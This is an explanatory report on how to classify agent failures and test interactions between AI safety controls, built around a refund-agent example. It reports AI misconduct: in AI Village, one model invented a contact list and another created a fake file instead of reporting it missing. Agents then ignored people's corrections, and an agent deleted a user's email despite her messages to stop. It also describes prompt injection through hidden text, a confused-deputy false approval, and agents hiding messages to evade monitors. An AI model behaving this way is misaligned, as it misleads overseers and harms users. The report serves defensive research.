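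The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists ten broad risks, including goal hijacking, tool misuse, memory poisoning, cascading failures and rogue agents. This list, too, mixes different kinds of categories, since memory poisoning is a form of attack, a cascading failure is a way for harm to spread, and a rogue agent is defined by its behaviour. The list is short and easy to remember, and it can be a sensible place to start, but it is a poor way to determine which team's control caused an incident.

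### One refund failure under each scheme

Two other taxonomies give controls a more explicit role. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort research on agent security along six dimensions. One is where in the system a control acts, which they treat as part of the response to a failure. They also list nine classes of failure and say that an incident can belong to several at once.

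Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sort failures into four levels. Level 1 covers technical components, level 2 the agent's cycle of choosing and checking actions, level 3 conduct that exceeds the agent's authority, and level 4 networks of agents and their governance. The levels are meant to overlap. For example, when an agent in a security test escapes its sandbox and affects real systems, Pan and colleagues find a failure at all four levels.

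The table applies each scheme to the redaction failure, in which masked card numbers disable the fraud check and one person collects refunds through five accounts. The classifications are interpretations, because none of the sources discusses this case.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Closest place for the redaction failure | Role of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu's LASM | Component and time | Tool execution, as a series of permitted refunds that together exceed the limit; no clear time class | Remedies |
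| MAESTRO | Component, with patterns across layers | Data operations, leading to a failure in security and compliance | Remedies, and parts that can fail |
| Lin and Zhang's 11 layers | Component | Data, leading to a silent failure in monitoring | Remedies, and parts that can fail |
| *Agent DoG* | Source, behaviour and harm | Incomplete information; no clear agent behaviour; financial harm | Remedies |
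| Microsoft | Failure mode | None of the seven new categories; resembles the small steps that testers used to avoid review | Remedies, and targets for attackers |
| OWASP agentic list | A mixture of risks | Cascading failures | Mainly remedies |
| Chen and colleagues | Six dimensions | Harmless actions that add up to harm | Responses to failures |
| Pan and colleagues | Level of failure | Missing data at level 1, leading to a failed check at level 2 | Remedies, and changes that require retesting |

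LASM's entry relies on what Chu calls semantic privilege escalation, in which each tool call is permitted but the combined effect goes beyond what anyone authorised. This describes the five refunds well, and it would also fit an agent that splits $180 into two payments of $90. But it describes only the payments, so someone who read just that label would probably try to fix the refund tool and never learn about the redaction.

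MAESTRO and the 11-layer stack do better because both can represent a problem that starts with the data and ends in a safeguard. Both also include safeguards among the things that can fail, but that is different from treating a working control as the cause. A reviewer using either scheme would have to notice independently that the missing card number came from a privacy rule working as intended, not from a broken feed or an attacker.

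### When a repair is also a change

Pan and colleagues come closest to treating a control as a possible cause of failure. They class tightening a guardrail or revising a policy as a repair, and say that any repair changes the system, so evidence that the old version was reliable may no longer apply to the new one. They recommend documenting each change and retesting the affected parts. They also give an example in which no single part appears to have failed on its own. An assistant retrieves an outdated maintenance procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

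Under this rule, switching on redaction would count as a change to the whole agent and lead to new tests elsewhere. Deciding which parts redaction affects is difficult, because the privacy team may not know that the fraud check uses card numbers and can't learn this from the category "data".

The shop could record this using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which Pan and colleagues adapt from engineering. FMEA is a structured list of how parts can fail, what causes each failure, how to detect it and which controls could prevent or limit it. Their version mostly lists controls as remedies, but the shop could also give each control its own entry. The entry for redaction would record that the card number is missing by design, that the fraud check needs it, and that repeat claims will therefore look like first claims. Someone would first have to ask the fraud team what its check relies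 on, because no category in any of the eight schemes can supply the answer.

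## What do these taxonomies show when they are applied to incidents and controls?

Even an incomplete taxonomy is useful if sorting real incidents with it shows where controls are missing. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) tried this with 62 documented failures of AI agents.

### Sorting 62 incidents

CASE divides agent systems by scale instead of by component and matches each scale with an older discipline. It uses control theory for a single agent, the theory of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, supervisory cybernetics for people overseeing agents, and engineering operations for running many agents at once.

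Of the 62 incidents, 35 came from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' own reports and researchers' disclosures, and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each involved an agent that planned and used tools, and each account explained how the failure happened. Telukunta and colleagues left out robots, self-driving cars and laboratory tests of hypothetical attacks. Forty-eight of the incidents date from 2025 or the first seven months of 2026.

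A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the relevant facts from each account, and fixed rules turned those facts into codes. Every incident has one primary layer and may have several secondary ones. The "involved" column in the table, calculated from the published codes, counts the incidents in which a layer is either primary or secondary.

| Layer | An incident belongs here if | Primary layer | Involved |
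|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent | A well-designed single agent would have prevented it | 52 (84%) | 53 (85%) |
| 2. Group | It required interaction between agents or something they shared | 7 (11%) | 17 (27%) |
| 3. Oversight | A person had a chance to step in but lacked the capacity, understanding or authority | 2 (3%) | 43 (69%) |
| 4. Operations | The problem lay in deployment, rollback, cost or missing monitoring | 1 (2%) | 49 (79%) |

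When several layers contributed to a failure, the primary layer is the earliest one that could have stopped it. The agent layer comes first, and it includes guardrails, tool permissions, spending caps and the means to shut an agent down. Few failures would get past all of these controls if they worked perfectly, so most incidents count as agent-layer failures.

Suppose hidden text in a receipt leads the shop's agent to propose a $640 refund, the supervisor approves it without reading it, and nobody notices for a month. Under Telukunta and colleagues' rule, the agent is the primary layer because a better guardrail could have stopped the refund, no matter how badly the later steps went. They had predicted that the group or oversight layer would be primary in a substantial share of incidents, but this was true of only 15%. They acknowledge that their rule makes incidents more likely to be assigned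 to the agent layer.

The counts would be very different if the primary layer were the last one that contributed rather than the first. Operations would then have 49 of the 62 incidents and the agent layer at most 11. Neither rule shows where most failures begin.

### Layers that appear together

Telukunta and colleagues therefore rely more on the secondary codes. They found at least one secondary code in 51 of the 62 incidents. Of the 52 incidents assigned to the agent layer, 43 (83%) also involved operations and 36 (69%, given as 68% in parts of the paper) involved oversight. They see this as evidence that the layers are coupled, meaning that trouble at one affects the others.

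The counts don't show a link between the agent layer and oversight. Oversight was also involved in 7 of the 10 incidents assigned to other layers, so incidents at the agent layer were no more likely than the rest to involve it. Ten incidents are too few to rule out a link, however, and two of them had oversight as their primary layer.

Even a strong association would not show that one layer caused a failure at another. In the $640 case, the guardrail and the supervisor may have failed for unrelated reasons, or the guardrail may have caused the supervisor's mistake by sending her 200 requests a day. The codes are the same either way. An operations code may mean only that the company had no monitoring to catch the problem, not that operations caused it.

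The secondary codes are also the least reliable part of the study. When Telukunta and colleagues gave the same instructions to a second model, GPT-5.6-terra, the two models disagreed on 32 of 363 candidate accounts, mostly over whether the system counted as an agent at all. Resolving those disagreements raised the total from 50 incidents to 62. For secondary layers, they measured

overlap = layers listed by both models / layers listed by either model.

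The models' average agreement on secondary layers was 0.173, so they seldom listed the same ones, and the first author settled the differences. This matters little for the agent layer's 85%, which comes almost entirely from primary codes. But 41 of the 43 incidents involving oversight depend on a secondary code, so the 69% for oversight could change considerably with another coder.

Telukunta and colleagues point out that public records also leave out most quiet failures. If the shop's redaction lets repeat refunds through, the shop may never notice, let alone publish a report. Even if it did, redaction and the fraud check would probably both fall within CASE's agent layer, so the incident would count as a failure at one layer and the connection between the two controls would be hidden.

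The paper does include an argument that an improvement at one layer can strain another. Human oversight works only if

*V*_human × *G* ≥ *V*_agents,

where *V*_human is the variety of situations people can handle unaided, *G* is how much their tools extend that capacity, and *V*_agents is the variety of behaviour the agents produce. Automated deployment makes it easy to add agents, which raises the right-hand side without changing the left. If the shop went from three agents to thirty, the number of pairs that could affect each other would rise from 3 to 435, while the supervisor would have the same hours in her day. Telukunta and colleagues report seeing this problem in companies where they ran such systems, but they give no measurements and concede that the quantities are hard to estimate.

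They also checked the documentation of 22 products for building, guarding or monitoring agents. None fully covered interactions between agents, and only three partly covered them. A buyer could use this comparison to find missing controls, but it doesn't show whether the products work well together.

### Finding controls for the refund limit

The shop's rule that refunds above $100 need authorisation is a simple test of how a taxonomy helps a team choose controls. Khoo and colleagues start from what an agent is able to do. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed mainly at Singapore's government technology agency, looks for risks in three places:

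- components, which are the model, tools, instructions and memory;
- design, which covers how agents connect, what they may access and how people monitor them;
- capabilities, such as running code, searching the web or making business transactions.

Each risk combines one of these sources with a way of failing and a resulting harm. The agent may fail by itself, someone may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. The draft register contains 46 risks and 88 controls. A team rates the impact and likelihood of each relevant risk from 1 to 5, then adds controls for those that score above its chosen thresholds. In one worked example, 38 risks apply to a research assistant. Ten of them exceed the thresholds, and the team adds 17 controls to address them.

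The refund rule falls under business transactions. The matching risk is that an agent makes a transaction beyond its approval limit, and three controls in the register fit it:

- A user confirms each transaction before it goes ahead.
- Someone confirms through a separate channel if the transaction looks risky.
- The agent only proposes transactions, and separate software carries them out.

The shop would have to adapt these controls. Its "user" is the customer, who will confirm her own refund, so the supervisor has to confirm it instead. The third control is probably the most valuable, because the separate software can require the supervisor's approval no matter what the model outputs.

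Working through one risk at a time makes it easy to miss the combined effect of the controls. At least five controls in the register require a person to approve or confirm actions, including sensitive messages and destructive changes to data. Each may be reasonable on its own, but the supervisor could receive all the requests, and the register has no step for adding them up.

Two of the framework's mandatory controls also conflict. One removes personal data from the agent's output, while the other logs all of the model's inputs and outputs, including that data. Khoo and colleagues warn that risks can remain when two or more capabilities interact, but the register has no entry for interactions between controls. They have not yet tested the framework in practice.

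### Deciding where the rule takes effect

Once the shop has chosen a control, it still has to decide where to put it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* proposes a method for this. The first step is to state the purpose of the rule, which here is to have a person judge large claims. The team then writes the rule as a list of seven items,

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩.

| Item | Meaning | Refund rule |
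|---|---|---|
| *a* | Who acts | The refund agent |
| *x* | The action | Issue a refund |
| *r* | What the action affects | The shop's payment account |
| φ | The condition | The amount is above $100 and the supervisor has not approved it |
| δ | The decision | Hold the refund and ask the supervisor |
| ε | The evidence | A record of the amount, her decision, her name and the time |
| *o* | The owner | The payments team |

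Next, the team considers whether software can enforce the rule while the agent runs. The method favours a runtime check when the harm must be prevented, the necessary facts are available beforehand, the rule is precise, it needs little human judgement, mistakes are hard to undo, and a log can clearly show what happened. The refund limit meets all six criteria. The paper's own example, a similar rule requiring human approval for purchases above €5,000, also rates highly.

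A rule that refunds should be fair would work poorly, because software can't apply it until someone decides what fairness means. The paper reaches the same conclusion about a requirement to rank suppliers fairly, which it assigns to careful design, human review of exceptions and later audits.

One rule can have parts in several places:

| Place | Part of the refund rule |
|---|---|
| Design | The agent can pay only through the refund tool and cannot change the limit |
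| Runtime check | The tool holds any refund above $100 that lacks approval |
| Human review | The supervisor decides whether to pay |
| Later assurance | Auditors match payments to approvals |

The list of seven items can also expose a mistake in the rule. As written, the condition looks at one payment at a time, so an agent can still split a $180 claim into two payments of $90. The method includes two questions that should catch this: whether a control preserves the purpose of the original rule, and whether it takes account of a series of actions. The shop could change the condition to

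this refund + earlier refunds on the order > $100.

The first $90 would still go through, but the second would need approval. The supervisor would judge the claim after the customer had already received half the money.

These lists, like the FMEA entries suggested earlier, could help the shop find conflicts between controls, although the paper does not propose this use. Someone could search them for every control that changes a value another control needs, provided each team had listed those values accurately. The method is a proposal with a worked example, so there is no evidence yet that teams who use it place controls better.

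### Tracing failures between agents

The procurement example has only one agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures that need at least two agents. They work at Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and wrote the report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published it in August 2026.

They divide systems by who can set the rules. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The shop could move out of the first group without noticing if a customer uses her own agent to submit a claim, because it would then be dealing with an agent that it doesn't control and may never have tested against.

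For each kind of failure, the report traces a chain:

risk factor → mechanism → failure → consequence.

A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely, and the mechanism is how that condition leads to the failure. Suppose the shop has separate order and refund agents, and its refund tool accepts an "approved" field that the refund agent fills in.

| Stage | What happens in the shop | A control that could help |
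|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | Agents can ask each other to act | Limit the authority that comes with each request |
| Mechanism | The order agent wrongly reports that the supervisor approved $180, and the refund agent marks the claim as approved | Check her actual approval again just before payment |
| Failure | The refund agent issues a payment that nobody authorised | Stop the agent and cancel the payment if there is still time |
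| Consequence | The shop loses $180 | Improve the controls after tracing the cause in the logs |

Security engineers call this failure a confused deputy, because an agent that has permission acts for one that doesn't. The first two controls in the table are meant to prevent the failure, and stopping the agent is meant to limit the damage. Reid and colleagues also include foundational controls, such as logs and agent identities, which other controls need, and assurance activities, which test whether the controls work.

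This chain is more informative than a pair of CASE codes because it includes a checkable claim about how one thing led to another. It could also describe a failure that a control caused. The risk factor would be the fraud team's decision to send doubtful cases to the supervisor, the mechanism would be her growing queue, and the failure would be her approval of a case she hadn't read. Reid and colleagues describe a similar chain, but it starts with agents working faster than people can review. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing agents when requests exceed the cap.

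In one of the report's real cases, an error spread between agents without any message passing between them. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet looked for the list and, instead of reporting that there wasn't one, created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The report recommends using models from different companies as a control against shared errors, but this group already had such a mix, so the control is at best a partial safeguard.

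### When the recommended controls conflict

Reid and colleagues describe two trade-offs that matter for combining controls. One is between legibility and capability. Many controls depend on people being able to read agents' messages and reasoning, but agents may work together more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't follow. Training that improves performance can therefore weaken oversight, even if nobody intended it to.

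The other trade-off is between coordination and privacy. Agents from different organisations need to share information to work together, but their messages can disclose too much. Suppose the courier's agent proposes collecting the cracked kettle on Thursday. The shop's agent replies that the customer is away until Friday, which is helpful but also reveals that her home is empty. Checking each message separately may not be enough, because the other agent can draw conclusions from what the shop's agent refuses or concedes over the whole conversation.

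Monitoring may also encourage an agent to hide information in coded messages if the agent's objectives conflict with what the monitor allows. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping both the messages between agents and the monitor's scores out of any training signal, so that training doesn't reward the agent for evading the monitor.

Some of the report's other recommendations could also work against each other. It suggests truncating or summarising the history of a long discussion to stop agents from reinforcing one another's mistakes. But summarising can lose an instruction to wait for approval, so a team using this control would need to pin such instructions.

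The report also recommends structured handoffs, in which agents pass each other forms instead of free text. In its example, a travel-booking agent receives a free-text request to book a trip to Sydney. It assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the departure airport field would have been blank, and the agent would have asked for the missing information.

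However, a form can also leave out information that has no field. If the shop's form contains only an order number, an amount and a reason, the supervisor's note about returning the faulty mixer first would not reach the refund agent. This example is an inference, not a measured result. A simple remedy would be to add a field for conditions and have the refund tool check it.

### Coding the inbox deletion

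When an OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's email, the primary layer under CASE's rules would probably be the agent layer, because a delete tool that waited for her confirmation would have prevented the loss. Oversight would be a secondary layer, since Yue noticed the deletions but could not stop them with her messages. Operations might be another if she could not restore the mail, which is unclear from the public accounts. The group layer would not apply because only one agent was involved.

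These codes leave out compaction, which Yue believes removed her instruction to wait. The codes would be the same if the agent had kept the instruction and disobeyed it, or if it had followed hidden text in an email. These failures would need different fixes, because pinning the instruction beside the summary would help only if the agent had lost it. The codes also don't distinguish between the agent starting the deletions and failing to stop when told.

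## How can a team tell whether a new control made the whole agent safer?

A team can find out whether a control caused a failure by running the same tasks with the control on and off and comparing the results. Sorting incidents by layer can't show this. When there are two controls, the effect of one may depend on whether the other is running, and testing them separately won't reveal that.

Testing each control separately is not always enough, because one control can disable another, as when masked card numbers disabled the shop's fraud check. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) recommends several layers of defence and states that each one "operates independently", but the shop's case shows that this isn't always true.

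### Four conditions instead of two

Suppose the shop adds a guardrail that blocks a refund if the payee's name differs from the account holder's. The privacy team now wants to redact customers' names as well as their card numbers. Before turning on name redaction, the shop runs a large set of test tickets under four conditions.

| Controls switched on | Wrongful refunds per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|
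| Neither | 40 |
| A only (redaction) | 38 |
| B only (guardrail) | 10 |
| Both | 22 |

Each team's own test looks fine. Redaction alone changes almost nothing, and the guardrail alone prevents 30 of the 40 wrongful refunds. Comparing the old agent with the finished one also looks good, because the rate falls from 40 to 22. The problem appears only in the last two rows, where adding redaction to the guardrail raises the rate from 10 to 22. The redaction software replaces each name it detects with REDACTED, so the payee and the account holder appear to match. The guardrail still stops some wrongful refunds because the software misses some names.

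The interaction effect measures how far the result for both controls differs from the sum of their separate effects. If *R* is the rate of harm under each condition, then

interaction = *R*(AB) − *R*(A) − *R*(B) + *R*(0) = 22 − 38 − 10 + 40 = +14.

Redaction alone prevented 2 wrongful refunds per 1,000, and the guardrail alone prevented 30. If these effects added up, the rate with both would be 8 per 1,000, but it is 22.

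Two controls can have a positive interaction and still be safer together than either is alone. If each cut the rate from 40 to 20, and both together cut it to 10, the controls would overlap and the interaction would be +10. So the shop also has to compare the rates themselves. In its case, the pair is safer than no controls but less safe than the guardrail alone.

Redaction may still be worth having for privacy. As with the card numbers, the payment system could compare the real names and send the guardrail only the result. The shop would then rerun the four conditions.

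The same conflict could appear in a different measure. If the guardrail blocked every refund with a redacted name, wrongful refunds would fall, but many customers with valid claims would not get their refunds.

### How many tasks are enough?

Chance affects all four rates, so the interaction is less certain than any one of them. With *n* separate tasks in each condition, its standard error is

SE = √(Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

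where the sum runs over the four rates written as fractions. With 1,000 tasks per condition, the standard error is about 10 per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction then runs from about −6 to +34, so the shop could not rule out an interaction of zero.

For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need roughly

*n* = 7.84 × Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.014² ≈ 4,300

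tasks per condition, or about 17,000 in all. Comparing both controls with the guardrail alone takes only about 1,700 tasks per condition. If the shop can afford just two conditions, it should run these two, since its decision is whether to add redaction to an agent that already has the guardrail. The other two conditions would show whether redaction does the same harm without the guardrail.

The shop can run fewer tasks if it chooses tickets in which the payee and the account holder often differ. If this made all four rates ten times higher, about 300 tasks per condition would be enough, although the rates would no longer describe ordinary tickets. Using the same tickets in every condition usually helps too, because differences between tickets then matter less. Running 10 tickets 100 times each is a poor substitute for running 1,000 different tickets.

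Testing every combination of controls soon becomes impractical. The shop's eight original controls can be combined in 256 ways, and even testing them in pairs would take 28 four-condition tests. The shop has to predict which pairs might conflict and test those.

### Four conditions in a simulated control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of ten guardrails and a safety advisor in a simulated nuclear power plant. The advisor was another agent that reviewed decisions. A team of agents, all running on the same model, operated the plant while an attacker sent them messages, for example posing as a manager. The attacker succeeded if the plant lost any of six critical safety functions. The simulator determined this directly, so no language model had to judge what counted as harm.

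The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the plant started in normal operation. Each condition had 72 sessions, and the last row comes from applying the formula above to the published rates.

| Controls switched on | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4 | 38.2 |
| Safety advisor only | 18.1 | 33.3 |
| Guardrails only | 20.8 | 33.3 |
| Both | 1.4 | 43.1 |
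| Interaction (percentage points) | −11.1 | +14.7 |

With GPT-5.4-mini, the two controls together worked far better than either alone. With Claude Haiku 4.5, each control seemed to help a little by itself, but the rate was highest with both. In the logs, the Claude Haiku advisor approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-5.4-mini advisor rejected, which may explain the difference.

The test was too small to establish either interaction. The 95% intervals run from about −28 to +6 points for GPT-5.4-mini and from about −8 to +37 for Claude Haiku. When the simulation began with an accident, the interaction for Claude Haiku was −3.6 instead of +14.7. The advisor's benefit to GPT-5.4-mini with the guardrails on, a drop from 20.8% to 1.4%, is harder to explain by chance, but Lee and colleagues caution that the sharpest differences depend on a single configuration and need repeated runs.

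### When two controls miss the same thing

Teams sometimes estimate the strength of two controls by multiplying their miss rates. If each misses 10% of fraudulent claims, this gives 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. The correct formula is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses).

The last term is B's miss rate among the claims A missed. It equals B's overall miss rate only if the two controls' misses are unrelated.

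Suppose the shop receives 1,000 fraudulent claims, and 50 of them depend on hidden text in an attachment that neither control reads. Each control misses those 50 and another 50 of the remaining 950. If these other misses are independent, both controls miss about 50 × 50 / 950 = 2.6 of the remaining claims. About 53 claims therefore get past both controls, whereas multiplying their 10% miss rates gives an estimate of 10.

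Controls that receive the same data are likely to miss the same problems. Chu points out, for instance, that two defences built into the model can both miss hostile text in a tool result. A person and a model can also miss the same problems. Anthropic's paid testers caught 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed.

The opposite claim, that different models fail on different attacks, needs the same check. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, which failed between 8.7% and 12.1% of the time. No attack defeated all four, and Lee and colleagues call the failures nearly disjoint. But if the failures were unrelated, only about 0.02 attacks would be expected to defeat all four at those rates, so finding none is weak evidence for the claim. About nine attacks would be expected to defeat at least two models, and thirteen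 did. The models' failures therefore look roughly unrelated, which is still useful.

Lee and colleagues add that a panel that acted only when all four models agreed would have stopped every attack in the set. They treat this as an upper bound. Such a panel would also stop a harmless action whenever any one member objected, so the members' false positives would add up.

### What to record

The shop should record at least six measures under every condition, because a count of wrongful refunds alone can't show whether the agent still does its job or how much the agent depends on each control.

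| Measure | What the shop counts | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Completed harm | Wrongful refunds paid | One control weakens another |
| Attempted harm | Wrongful refunds proposed, including blocked ones | The model proposes more, but a guardrail hides the change |
| Task success | Valid claims settled correctly | The agent refuses work or gives up |
| False positives | Harmless actions flagged or stopped | A check lacks information or is too strict |
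| Delay | Time from ticket to settlement | Checks and retries slow the agent down |
| Human workload | Requests per day and minutes per request | A control moves its hard cases to the supervisor |

Someone with the full records should decide which test refunds were wrongful. If the shop counted only the refunds its fraud check flagged, redaction would seem to improve the results because it disabled the check.

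To separate attempted from completed harm, Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, sorts attacks by the layer that decided the outcome:

- the model refuses, or does only the harmless part of the task;
- the model starts the harmful action and then stops by itself;
- the model goes through with the whole action, but another part of the agent blocks it;
- the harm occurs.

Suppose a model update leaves completed wrongful refunds at 10 per 1,000 but raises blocked attempts from 30 to 90. The shop loses no more money than before, but it now depends much more on the guardrail, so redaction could do more damage. Han classifies each attack by its final outcome, so the shop would have to count repeated attempts separately.

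The team should measure task success as well as harm, because an agent can avoid paying wrongful refunds by doing nothing. Li and Zhao found that some models trained to resist prompt injection failed even harmless tasks. The team should also measure some harms that the new control isn't meant to affect, since CrossRiskEval found that reducing one risk can raise another.

A control that improves one of these measures often worsens another. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared six guardrails for agents that act in a physical environment and found consistent trade-offs among protection, usability and efficiency. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently took more time and computation. They also found few measures besides attack success rate that can be compared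 across studies.

### Safe results and safe behaviour

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCanary*, score agents on three measures:

- Outcome safety is whether the agent avoided causing harm in the test environment.
- Security awareness is whether the agent recognised the danger and responded appropriately.
- Task utility is whether the agent completed the legitimate part of the task.

The benchmark has 496 basic tasks, which agents carry out with working tools in isolated test environments. For tasks that combine a legitimate request with a danger from elsewhere, the total is

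total = 0.6 × outcome safety + 0.2 × awareness + 0.2 × utility.

Claude Opus 4.6 grades the full record of each run using instructions written for that task. It also came first among the twelve models tested, so a second judge would have made the ranking more convincing.

The separate scores show differences that a single attack rate would not. When emails and web pages contained hidden instructions alongside the content the task needed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for outcome safety but below 25 for awareness. It usually avoided harm without identifying the attack. Li and colleagues think a small change to the attack might defeat this kind of safety. That is plausible, but they did not test whether low awareness predicts later failures.

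They also added three security products, one at a time, to agents running on five open-weight models. The table shows total scores averaged over five kinds of attack, where higher is better.

| Model | No added defence | ClawKeeper | SecureClaw | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 61.6 | 64.1 | 62.8 | 60.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.6 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0 | 55.3 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
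| Qwen3.5-35B | 41.5 | 47.1 | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.8 | 40.8 | 36.3 | 41.5 |

Scores rose in 12 of the 15 cases, by up to 8 points, and fell in the other three. The same product could help one model and hurt another. Some of the smallest changes may be noise.

The total score can hide a large drop in task success. In the hidden-instruction tests just described, Shield cut GLM-5's rate of unsafe outcomes from 9.4% to 5.0% under one form of attack, but also cut its task success rate from 96.1% to 85.1%. The total score still rose, from 77.4 to 82.0. A shop that looked only at the total might install Shield without expecting the agent to leave more tickets unfinished.

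Some of the runs with and without a defence may also have used different tasks, which would make their results hard to compare. For GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5, the published percentages for memory attacks without a defence fit a sample of 23 tasks and can't come from all 104. Because Li and colleagues tested each product alone, their results also don't show how any two would work together.

### Tracing a harmful result to its source

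When a test finds a harmful combination, the team still has to find out which part went wrong. An ordinary trace may contain only what the model requested and what the tool reported. Suppose a customer receives $64 twice, but the trace contains only one refund call and one confirmation. A record from the operating system might show that the payment program sent two requests because the first timed out. The fault would then be in the tool, and retraining the model or checking its calls more strictly would not fix it.

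*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes AScope, a system that collects agents' messages and tool calls along with events such as starting a program, opening a file or contacting another computer. AScope matches these records by time and by the programs and files involved, then joins them into a graph. It ranks the paths through the graph by risk, and a language model checks the riskiest for leaks, unauthorised access and departures from the user's request.

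In ten simulated attacks, AScope identified 55 of the 72 agents, programs, files and other items involved, with two false alarms. It reconstructed only 13 of the 23 complete attack paths, with three false alarms. The paths matter more for finding the source of a failure, because a team needs to know the order in which things went wrong. When the same model received the raw logs without the graph linking the records, its F1 score for identifying items (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) fell from 85.3% to 21.9%.

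Cai and colleagues also tested AScope on 645 agent runs for which they had no operating-system records. AScope and a rival system each found 284 of the 288 successful attacks, but AScope wrongly flagged 81 of the other 357 runs, while the rival wrongly flagged 35. Analysing one simulated attack with about 2,000 log entries took between 52 and 197 seconds, depending on the model. That would be acceptable for an investigation but too slow for a check before each refund. Operating-system records also differ between platforms and add to the private data already in traces.

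AScope looks for attacks, and the name redaction would leave nothing unusual for it to find. To locate that fault, the team needs the trace to also record what each control received and decided. An entry showing that the guardrail compared REDACTED with REDACTED and found a match would point to the cause. The team could then rerun the ticket with the real names to confirm it.

### Releasing the control

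The shop could release its name redaction in five steps.

1. **Predict which layers it affects.** The privacy team asks the other teams what relies on customers' names. It should also ask the supervisor, who may need them to judge a claim.

2. **Run the four conditions.** The shop tests redaction with each control that step 1 identified. It decides in advance how much extra harm, delay or work it will accept, so that nobody adjusts the limits to fit the results. Switching off one safeguard for a test leaves the others to carry the risk, so the tests should use simulated payments.

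3. **Repeat the test after a model or framework changes.** In AgentCanary, the same model's score differed by up to 15 points between frameworks. Smaller changes can matter too. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) ran 5,040 tests of memory attacks with nine models and six defences, and some results did not recur in a later software environment. Identical models and prompts could give opposite results after a reload or update of the software running the model. Repeating each test 40 times did not reveal this, because the repeats did not cover those changes.

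4. **Introduce it gradually.** The shop might start with 5% of tickets, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Small trials can be falsely reassuring. At 22 wrongful refunds per 1,000 tickets, there is still about an 11% chance of seeing none in the first 100. In 500 tickets, the shop would expect 11 wrongful refunds with both controls and 5 with the guardrail alone, a difference that chance could easily hide. The trial is therefore better at catching large failures than at confirming the results of step 2.

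5. **Keep a way back.** A switch that turns redaction off is only part of this. Any notes the agent stored during the trial still contain REDACTED, and a later search may retrieve them. The shop has to keep the original names in a protected store until the trial ends, or it will have no way to repair those notes.
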